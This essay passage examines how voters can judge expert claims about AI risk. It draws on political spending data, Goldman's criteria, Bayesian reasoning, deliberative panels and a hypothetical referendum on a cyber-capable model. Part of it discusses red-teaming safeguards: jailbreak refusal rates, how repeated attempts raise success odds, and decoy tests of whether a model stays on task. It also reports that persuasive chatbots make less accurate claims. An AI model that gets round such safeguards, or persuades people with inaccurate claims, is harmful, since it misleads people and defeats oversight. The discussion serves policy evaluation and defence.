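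In November Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, joined the warnings and urged his industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. Common Dreams, which reported the exchange, also quoted the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who said, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." Cosmology gives her no obvious advantage on that question.

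### Money and conflicts of interest

The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that made it. They run the tests and read the internal reports, and many own shares that will lose value if a regulator blocks the release. Outsiders have less to gain from a release but see much less of this evidence. Few experts have both independence and full access, as the complaints about OpenAI's embedded assessors showed.

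Safety groups have a different kind of interest because they depend on donors who think AI is dangerous. A researcher who concluded that it was harmless could lose a grant and many friends. Anthropic has both kinds of interest, since it sells frontier models and its reputation for caution helps sell them. According to *Public First*, from the tracker Citation Needed, critics suspect that the rules Anthropic supports would help its business.

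Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on political influence in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterm elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

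| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic and several of its employees |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |

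NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* is the source for the totals and election results. Citation Needed, which uses federal filings, is the source for the donations and the Bores figures, and its *Leading the Future* covers the industry's side. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the committee received $3.41 million between April and June, almost all of it from eight donors. Six of them worked at Anthropic and gave about 93% of the money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Jan Leike, who gave $400,000, left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly complained that it had put products ahead of safety.

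Filings don't list every donor, because Public First belongs to a non-profit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections. The condition has limited effect, because the gift can pay for other work and free other donors' money for campaigning. Leading the Future also has a non-profit with secret donors.

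Estimates of total spending vary for similar reasons. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million for House and Senate races, while the two networks' own totals come to about $117 million. The larger figure includes spending on some state races, such as $2 million of advertising for Florida's new governor, and probably other costs.

The money probably didn't persuade many voters about AI. Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents, but he lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to closely contested general-election races, so Leading the Future's high success rate mainly shows that it backed candidates who were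 going to win anyway. It spent roughly $5 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Each network spent more in 2026 than food companies raised against California's food-labelling measure in 2012. That money would be better spent on a ballot measure if either side feared one.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He called his essay *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* and proposed five kinds of evidence:

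1. The arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What people who can judge expertise think of them, including any degrees and prizes they have awarded.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Voters can follow only part of the arguments about AI risk, because many of the premises are technical. Goldman thought they could still notice who answers an objection and who avoids it, although he accepted that a quick, smooth answer might only show practice in debating. A 2023 debate in Toronto suggests that watching experts answer each other doesn't change many minds. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and only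 a few per cent changed sides. Arguments about a bill's wording are much more useful to a novice, since anyone who read SB 1047's definition of a shutdown could see that Li had misdescribed it.

Counting experts does not settle the question either. Grace's survey found a wide range of opinion, with large groups putting the risk above and below 10%. The counts would also be weaker evidence if many researchers had picked up their opinions from the same few people. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, for the same reason that Condorcet's theorem fails when voters all copy one expert.

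Prizes are even less help to voters judging rival experts. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think AI could end humanity, while LeCun thinks the idea is absurd. The award's judges had no reason to ask whether the three were good at forecasting what people and machines would do decades later.

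Voters can reasonably discount some testimony because of the speaker's interests, such as an investor's claim that his investments don't need regulation. But respected people with no obvious financial motive are on both sides, and honest people can be wrong.

Track records would be the best evidence if there were more of them. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can see whether the eclipse happens on time. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and need more. In 2022 LeCun said that even a far more advanced language model would not know that a book on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could answer that kind of question within about a year. These mistakes were in opposite directions,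 so they don't favour one side.

The forecasts of the laboratory employees who supported SB 1047 have held up somewhat better so far. They wrote in 2024 that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including cyberattacks on infrastructure, and two years later OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking. This lends some weight to their nearer-term forecasts, but nobody can have a track record of correctly predicting human extinction.

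### How much an expert's word should change a voter's mind

Suppose a voter thinks there is a probability *p* that a model is safe, and an expert then calls it safe. Let *a* be the chance that the expert would say so if the model were safe, and *b* the chance if it were not. Bayes' rule gives the voter's new belief:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{expert says safe}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The table starts from even odds, *p* = 50%. The figures for the experts are invented.

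| What the voter hears | Chance of hearing it if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | New belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid expert says "safe" | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| An independent expert says "safe" | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The independent expert says "safe" and a second expert repeats it | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Two independent experts reach the same view separately | 64% | 4% | 94% |
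| The paid expert says "unsafe" | 5% | 20% | 20% |

When the model is safe, the paid expert is right more often than the independent one, but the paid expert would probably call the model "safe" whether or not it was, so the voter learns little. It would take about eight paid experts, each judging separately, to tell the voter as much as one independent expert, and colleagues at the same company hardly judge separately.

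A second expert who only repeats the first adds no evidence, because the second would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong. In practice, experts often copy only in part. If the second expert copied half the time and judged independently the other half, belief would rise to about 86%.

A warning from the paid expert is strong evidence because it goes against the expert's interest. It lowers the voter's belief in safety to 20%, as far as a warning from the independent expert would. This is the best reason to take Hubinger seriously, but it holds only if Anthropic's staff gain by sounding reassuring. People who think that talk of danger makes the company's products seem more powerful would use different numbers. If an employee would warn of danger 80% of the time when it was real and 60% when it wasn't, a warning would raise a voter's belief in the danger only from 50% to 57%.

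When a campaign attacks an expert's funding, it wants voters to think that the expert would have given the same answer whatever the truth.

### What experiments show about endorsements

Some voters use the same information quite well, though they don't do this arithmetic. In November 1988 Californians faced five rival measures on insurance reform, after campaigns that cost more than $80 million. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He asked how they had voted, what they knew about the measures and whether they knew what the insurance industry wanted.

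Voters who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters. Those who knew neither voted differently. People who knew the industry's position may have differed in other ways too, so the survey doesn't prove that this knowledge alone caused the similarity. But it is good evidence that voters can manage without studying every clause.

The cue worked because insurers had a clear common interest, and most drivers thought it was opposed to their own. Voters would find it harder to take a cue from AI companies in this way. On SB 1047, a voter who wanted to do the opposite of "the AI industry" would have had to decide whether to vote against OpenAI, which opposed the bill, or Musk, who supported it.

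Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later set out when listeners should trust a speaker. The speaker has to know something they don't, and they have to believe that he shares their interests. A penalty for lying, a real chance that someone will check the claim, or a loss the speaker takes by making it can substitute for shared interests. Coxon's loss of his shares is an example of the last. It makes it more likely that he believed what he said, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

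### Consensus and false balance

Telling people about a scientific consensus has a real but small effect on their own beliefs, although many campaigns assume that voters will follow the consensus once they hear about it. A 2022 analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. Hearing about the consensus changed people's estimate of how far scientists agreed by about half a standard deviation, but changed their own belief in the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. In a 2024 study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the climate consensus made people slightly more worried but did not directly increase support for public action.

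A misleading list of signatories can cancel the effect of telling people that experts agree. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and this raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a real petition, purportedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists who disagreed, few of whom were climate scientists, and their estimate fell by about nine points. The estimate hardly changed among people who saw both.

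News reports can have a similar effect without stating anything false. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) gave 320 students different articles on vaccines and autism. Students who read a "balanced" article, with claims for and against a link, were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

Hearing from one expert on each side can make experts seem more divided, even to people who know exactly how many agree. Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements, and some participants also read one comment from each side. On questions where nearly all the economists agreed, those who read the comments thought the panel was more divided than those who saw only the numbers.

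For AI, it is hard to tell when giving both sides equal weight creates a false balance. Pairing one expert from each side misrepresents vaccine research, but it may fairly represent opinion on whether AI carries a 10% risk of extinction. It would be misleading on narrower questions, such as whether frontier models can find flaws in software, where experts disagree mostly about how well the models do it. A debate programme that asks "Is AI dangerous?" combines both kinds of question and may leave viewers doubting facts that hardly any expert disputes.

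Few experiments seem to have tested how disagreement among AI experts affects the public. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice of studies in other fields found that open disagreement between experts tends to reduce trust and belief, while technical uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, usually does little harm. An expert who gives a range of 2% to 20% may therefore lose less credibility than two experts who contradict each other.

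The closest evidence on AI comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), who tested the effects of warnings in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about bias or misinformation. Researchers who focus on present harms had feared that talk of extinction would distract the public from them. These results count against that, at least for the few minutes after reading.

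### Persuasion by AI systems

Voters can now also ask an AI system to explain a ballot measure, and these systems are unusually persuasive. A 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues examined conversations between nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate, so a chatbot can sound like an expert even when some of its evidence is wrong.

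In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford compared such systems with skilled people. The systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than changed answers on a questionnaire. It is still uncertain how much of this would carry over to a campaign, where voters can ignore a chatbot and hear from the other side the next day.

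Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had Massachusetts residents talk to a chatbot about the state's 2024 ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, and the conversations had large effects on support for it. The chatbot's developer had no particular stake in that measure, but in a vote on releasing AI models, voters might consult a chatbot whose maker is funding one of the campaigns.

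## Ways of testing expert evidence before a vote

Most voters never get to question an expert, so several places have someone else check the evidence and report back. Oregon has used small panels of ordinary voters. Switzerland and California rely on official booklets, with some checks on what goes into them. An American engineer once proposed a court for scientific disputes. These methods would be harder to use for an unreleased AI model, because the company that wants to release it holds most of the evidence.

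### How Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review works

Oregon's legislature created the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009 and made it permanent in 2011. A state commission chooses a ballot measure, and a non-profit called Healthy Democracy has usually run the panel. Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, describe the 2014 version, which took four days:

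1. The organisers draw about 20 registered voters at random, balanced by age, gender, party, education, ethnicity and place of residence.
2. On the first day, the panel learns how the process works and what the measure would do.
3. On the second, the members compare claims supplied by the two campaigns, look for contradictions and turn these into questions. Advocates from both sides then answer together, so each can challenge the other.
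4. The third day brings two more of these hearings.
5. On the last day, the panel agrees on a list of key findings by a large majority and writes the best arguments for and against.
6. The state prints the resulting page, unedited, in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

The 2010 and 2012 panels lasted five days and heard neutral experts, who could confirm or debunk what the campaigns said. The organisers mostly dropped these witnesses in 2014, partly because finding them was expensive. The share of panel members who said they had definitely learned enough to decide fell from 90% in 2010 to 71% in 2014. Harder subjects may explain some of the drop, but without a neutral witness the members had to settle technical disputes using only what the two campaigns told them.

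### The panel on Measure 92

In August 2014 a panel of 20 reviewed Measure 92, a food-labelling proposal that Oregonians later rejected by 837 votes. Eleven members opposed it and nine supported it. Their findings, reprinted in the Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021), supported arguments on both sides. The panel accepted that labels would help shoppers make informed choices and that food prices had not risen in countries that introduced them. It also found that the labels would not identify the modified ingredient, and that most of the cost would come from keeping crops separate on their way to the shop.

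The page had two clear faults. One finding wrongly implied that the measure required labels on unmodified food. Another was an opinion, that shops should label modified salmon if they ever sold it. Gastil and colleagues rated 91.3% of the page's sentences as free of errors, the lowest score among nine reviews, which averaged 98%. The review was also badly run. The organisers changed the agenda as they went along, and at times neither the panel nor the moderators knew whether a vote was to select findings for editing or to approve them for print.

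Other voters can learn very little from the 11–9 vote. Two weeks later a panel in Colorado considered a similar measure, heard some of the same advocates and split 11–9 the other way. If well-informed voters were evenly divided, about a third of random panels of 20 would split 11–9 one way or the other. A committee of the City Club of Portland (2014), a local civic group, had also studied Measure 92 and recommended a yes vote. A panel's findings are more useful to voters than its tally, if someone checks them against the text of the measure.

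### Effects on voters' knowledge and choices

Reading a panel's page makes people better informed. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined survey experiments on 13 reviews in five states, with 10,872 registered voters. The researchers showed some people the panel's page, then asked everyone true-or-false questions about the measure. About 60% of those who had seen the page picked the right answer, compared with 44% of those who had not. In the same paragraph, the researchers also put the gain at about 10 points, which may be the safer figure. The page also did better than the official voter guide alone, by 50% to 44%, and it helped Democrats and Republicans about equally.

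The average effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and the researchers measured it after giving people the page, while it was fresh in their minds. In the real election of 2014, according to the earlier report, 54% of likely voters in Oregon had heard of the reviews and 36% of voters read the panels' pages. Gastil and colleagues wrote that report for the Democracy Fund, which had also helped pay for the 2014 reviews. The National Science Foundation was the main funder of the research.

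There is much less evidence on how people vote. In 2010 a panel opposed longer mandatory sentences by 21 to 3. Gastil and colleagues concluded that reading the panel's page probably reduced support for the measure, which still passed with 57%. But this review was the only one of the 13 that did not improve voters' knowledge. If both findings are right, some readers may simply have followed the panel's lopsided vote.

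The researchers also suggest that the review may have decided the result on Measure 92. This is possible because roughly half a million Oregonians read a panel's page that year, and 419 people switching from no to yes would have reversed the result. But with a margin that small, almost any advertisement or newspaper editorial could have decided it too.

The programme probably no longer runs, since the 2023 paper was meant to cover every review and includes none after 2018. The legislature never gave the reviews steady public funding, so they depended on donations.

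### Official voter booklets and their critics

The Swiss government writes the booklet that every voter receives. An initiative's sponsors supply their own arguments, but the government can change or reject statements that are defamatory or grossly untrue. It used this power before a March 2026 vote on protecting cash, according to blue News' *Bargeld-Initiative*. The sponsors wanted to write that their initiative protected a "right" to pay with cash. Officials called this grossly untrue because the initiative would not have obliged shops to accept cash.

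Sponsors have no similar power over what the government writes, as the environmental campaigner Franziska Herren found a few months later. Her food initiative would have had the government aim to raise the country's net food self-sufficiency from nearly 50% to at least 70% within ten years. The booklet presented the 70% as a binding target, but Herren said it was only an aspiration. The difference mattered because opponents were warning that the state would have to force people to eat less meat.

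On 30 July Herren filed a complaint with the government of the canton of Bern. She asked for a correction, or else a postponement of the vote, or else an annulment of the result (Le News, *Backers of the safe food initiative accuse government of deception*, 2026). The Federal Chancellery, which edits the booklet, stood by its reading, citing a clause in the initiative that required the new rules to be met within ten years (Watson, *La brochure pour les votations contiendrait des informations «trompeuses»*). Blunschi (2026), in *Wie Franziska Herren die Ernährungsinitiative kleinredet*, accused Herren of playing down her own text. Both readings seem defensible, since a duty to aim for something is weaker than a duty to achieve it. The booklet could have said that lawyers might disagree.

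Voters rejected the initiative on 27 September, and the first projection already showed a clear defeat (Moneycab's *Ernährungsinitiative wird gemäss Hochrechnung klar abgelehnt* (2026)). No court decided who was right about the 70%, because the Federal Supreme Court declined to consider two appeals, one about the booklet and one about the government's press releases and its report to parliament. The headline of Blick's *Initiative sur l'alimentation* describes the appeals as rejected, but the court did not examine whether the information was misleading. The constitution normally bars appeals to the court against acts of the government or parliament.

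The court can annul a vote if the government misinformed the public. According to Swissinfo's *«Abstimmungsbeschwerden sind zum politischen Instrument geworden»*, it has done so once, over a 2016 initiative on the taxation of married couples. The government had told voters that the tax system disadvantaged about 80,000 two-earner couples, when the real number was about 454,000. The initiative lost narrowly, and the court annulled the result three years later. In the same article, the political scientist Isabelle Stadelmann notes that complaints are also a campaign tactic, because they cast doubt on the other side's credibility before the debate has properly begun.

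Ministers can also influence voters outside the booklet. Official guidelines advise them to avoid inviting outsiders to press conferences about a vote where possible. In March 2026 the justice minister, Beat Jans, appeared with union and business leaders to oppose an initiative to limit the population, and the party behind it demanded sanctions (Watson's *L’UDC exige des sanctions contre ce conseiller fédéral*). In November the Federal Supreme Court rejected a citizen's complaint about an interview a cantonal minister gave before the same vote, according to Blick's *Le TF rejette un recours contre la votation* (2026).

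Before California prints its voter guide, the state puts the draft on public display for 20 days, and any voter can ask a judge to change or delete a passage. The judge needs clear and convincing proof that the passage is false or misleading, and the change must not seriously delay the printing. Supporters of food labels used this process in 2012 to get "all" changed to "some" in the official analysis of Proposition 37.

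But the guide still went out with the altered FDA quotation, and the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics didn't notice its expired position in the guide until the 20 days were over. A judge can easily compare a quotation with its source if someone complains in time, but would find it much harder to establish in a few days that a forecast is false. The claim that labels would cost a family $400 a year was therefore fairly safe from this kind of review.

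### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and engineer who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an institution for judging scientific disputes in 1967. A presidential advisory group worked out the details in 1976, by which time people called it the science court. It would have worked roughly like this:

1. The organisers separate the factual questions from the political ones. The court might consider how strong a field a power line produces, for example, but not whether to build the line.
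2. Each side lists its factual claims, and the other side accepts or disputes each one. The accepted claims become findings without a hearing.
3. Experts from the two sides cross-examine each other on the remaining claims. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result.
4. The judges publish what they think the evidence supports and how uncertain it is, without recommending a policy.

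The second step may be the most useful. In the dispute over SB 1047, it would have forced opponents to defend or drop the claim that the bill's shutdown requirement applied to models other people had downloaded.

Critics doubted that judges could separate facts from values, for the reason the philosopher Richard Rudner gave. They also worried that cross-examination rewards skilled debaters and pushes scientists to sound more certain than they are. They objected, too, that the public would treat a ruling as final even though new research might overturn it within a year. Kantrowitz's defenders could answer that campaigns already do most of this damage without any cross-examination.

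Nobody seems to have held a full science court. In the late 1970s, Minnesota's governor offered one to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the farmers and the power companies never agreed on its terms, partly because the farmers' objections went well beyond health effects. In the 1980s, Kantrowitz and the political scientist Roger Masters tried a smaller version at Dartmouth College, in which opposing scientists debated missile defence in space. The Minnesota dispute suggests that a science court works only if both sides accept in advance that the factual questions matter, because people who object to a project for other reasons have little to gain from one.

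### Evidence that only the developer has

In the food-labelling campaigns, anyone could buy modified maize and test it, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access or the law requires it. Some test results are also dangerous to publish, such as a newly discovered flaw in hospital software or the wording that got past a model's safeguards. Voters could get information about the model from three main sources.

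| Source | What it could tell voters | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| System card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards | Test results in some detail, including unflattering ones | The developer picks the tests and usually publishes on release, which is too late for a vote |
| Government institute | Whether independent testers get the same results, including on tests too dangerous for most outsiders | Often depends on voluntary access, and the government may want the model released |
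| Embedded outside evaluators | What the developer's staff know, such as failed tests, known gaps in the safeguards and internal disagreements | The developer engages them and may limit what they can see or publish |

Embedded evaluators could add the most, because the other two sources describe the model only as it was on the day of a test. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised such evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. But the companies would still set the risk thresholds, as Landemore and Tang objected. For a public vote, the evaluators would need a written right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and their pay would need to come from a source the company doesn't control.

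Testers can keep dangerous details secret and still tell voters what they need to know, which is how many attacks the testers tried, how many worked and under what conditions. The software flaws can stay secret until someone has fixed them. Each campaign could send a few experts to read the full report in a secure room and then tell the public whether the public summary was fair. Courts use a similar arrangement when a lawsuit involves trade secrets.

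A company could still hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous, so someone independent should decide what stays secret. The law could also borrow from the courts, where a judge can let the jury assume that evidence a party destroyed or withheld would have hurt that party. If a developer refused a test, the official booklet could tell voters that it refused and what the test would have measured.

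### A hypothetical vote on a dangerous model

Suppose a country's parliament calls a referendum on a hypothetical model, X. Its developer has rated X at its highest level of cyber risk, as OpenAI did with Astra, and wants to offer it to all paying customers with safeguards against hacking requests. The weights would stay on the company's computers. The vote is in six months, and the law blocks the release until then, so X can't come out during the campaign. The question is "May the developer offer X to the general public?"

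The two campaigns first submit their claims, and a neutral office separates fact from opinion in any claim that mixes them. The developer freezes the version of the model it wants to release, so that the version tested is the one sold. The main claims could then go to different people for testing.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Test before the vote | What remains for voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X can break into well-protected systems without human help | Fact | A government institute repeats the developer's tests on copies of real systems | Very little |
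| The safeguards stop criminals | Fact and forecast | Hired hackers try to get past them for a fixed time | Whether real criminals will do better |
| X stays within its assigned task | Fact | Two separate teams set up decoy targets | Whether the remaining failure rate is tolerable |
| X will help defenders more than attackers | Forecast | Hospitals and power companies use X for two months and count the flaws they fix | Whether the trial is typical |
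| A rival will soon release something similar | Forecast | Forecasters look at how quickly rivals caught up before | How much a short delay is worth |
| The developer will withdraw X if it causes harm | Promise | Lawyers check whether anyone can enforce it | Whether to trust the company |
| The benefits are worth the danger | Value judgement | None | All of it |
| Patients in hospitals with old software should not bear this risk | Value judgement | None, although experts can estimate how many are exposed | Nearly all of it |

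The testers of X's safeguards should report how many skilled attackers got through in, say, a week, instead of how many single requests X refused, because a criminal can keep trying. Suppose X refuses 91.5% of requests written to trick it, the rate OpenAI reported for Astra. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. In practice the chance may be lower, because a model that refuses one version of a request may well refuse the next, and the company may ban the account. Even if all 50 hired attackers failed, up to about 6% of similar attackers might still succeed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

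The trial in hospitals is a limited release, so parliament would have to authorise it separately. Without the trial, the claim about defenders would rest entirely on opinion. Some of the organisations should have old equipment and few engineers, because a bank with a large security team would probably fix its software much faster than a rural hospital.

No test can settle the forecasts within six months, but voters could still learn something about how well the forecasters predict. Before the tests begin, experts from both sides would write down what they expect, such as how many of the 50 attackers will succeed. By election day, voters would know whose predictions had been closer. Each expert would then have a short track record, which is evidence that Goldman's novices usually lack. An expert who missed every result would deserve less trust, though one who predicted the results well may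 still be wrong about a catastrophe.

A science court could then hold hearings on the claims still in dispute. A panel of voters like Oregon's could also question the experts and write a page for the booklet. The panel should hear neutral witnesses, and someone should check its draft against the test reports before it goes to print.

Suppose all this works, and both sides agree that X would prevent $2 billion of damage in its first year by helping defenders. They also agree the main danger is one large attack costing $20 billion. If money were all that mattered, releasing X would make sense as long as the chance of that attack was below 10%, because 10% of $20 billion is $2 billion. But one group of experts puts the chance at 2% and the other at 20%, and no test can settle the disagreement before the vote. Voters would have to decide which group to believe, using the forecasters' short track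 records as a guide.

Even if everyone accepted the 5% estimate, which makes the expected damage $1 billion, people could reasonably vote either way. Some would accept the average gain. Others would refuse because the gain would be spread thinly across millions of customers, while the attack might kill patients in a few hospitals. Many might prefer to let only hospitals and power companies use X, but they couldn't vote for that on a single yes-or-no question. Parliament could add a second question on limited access.
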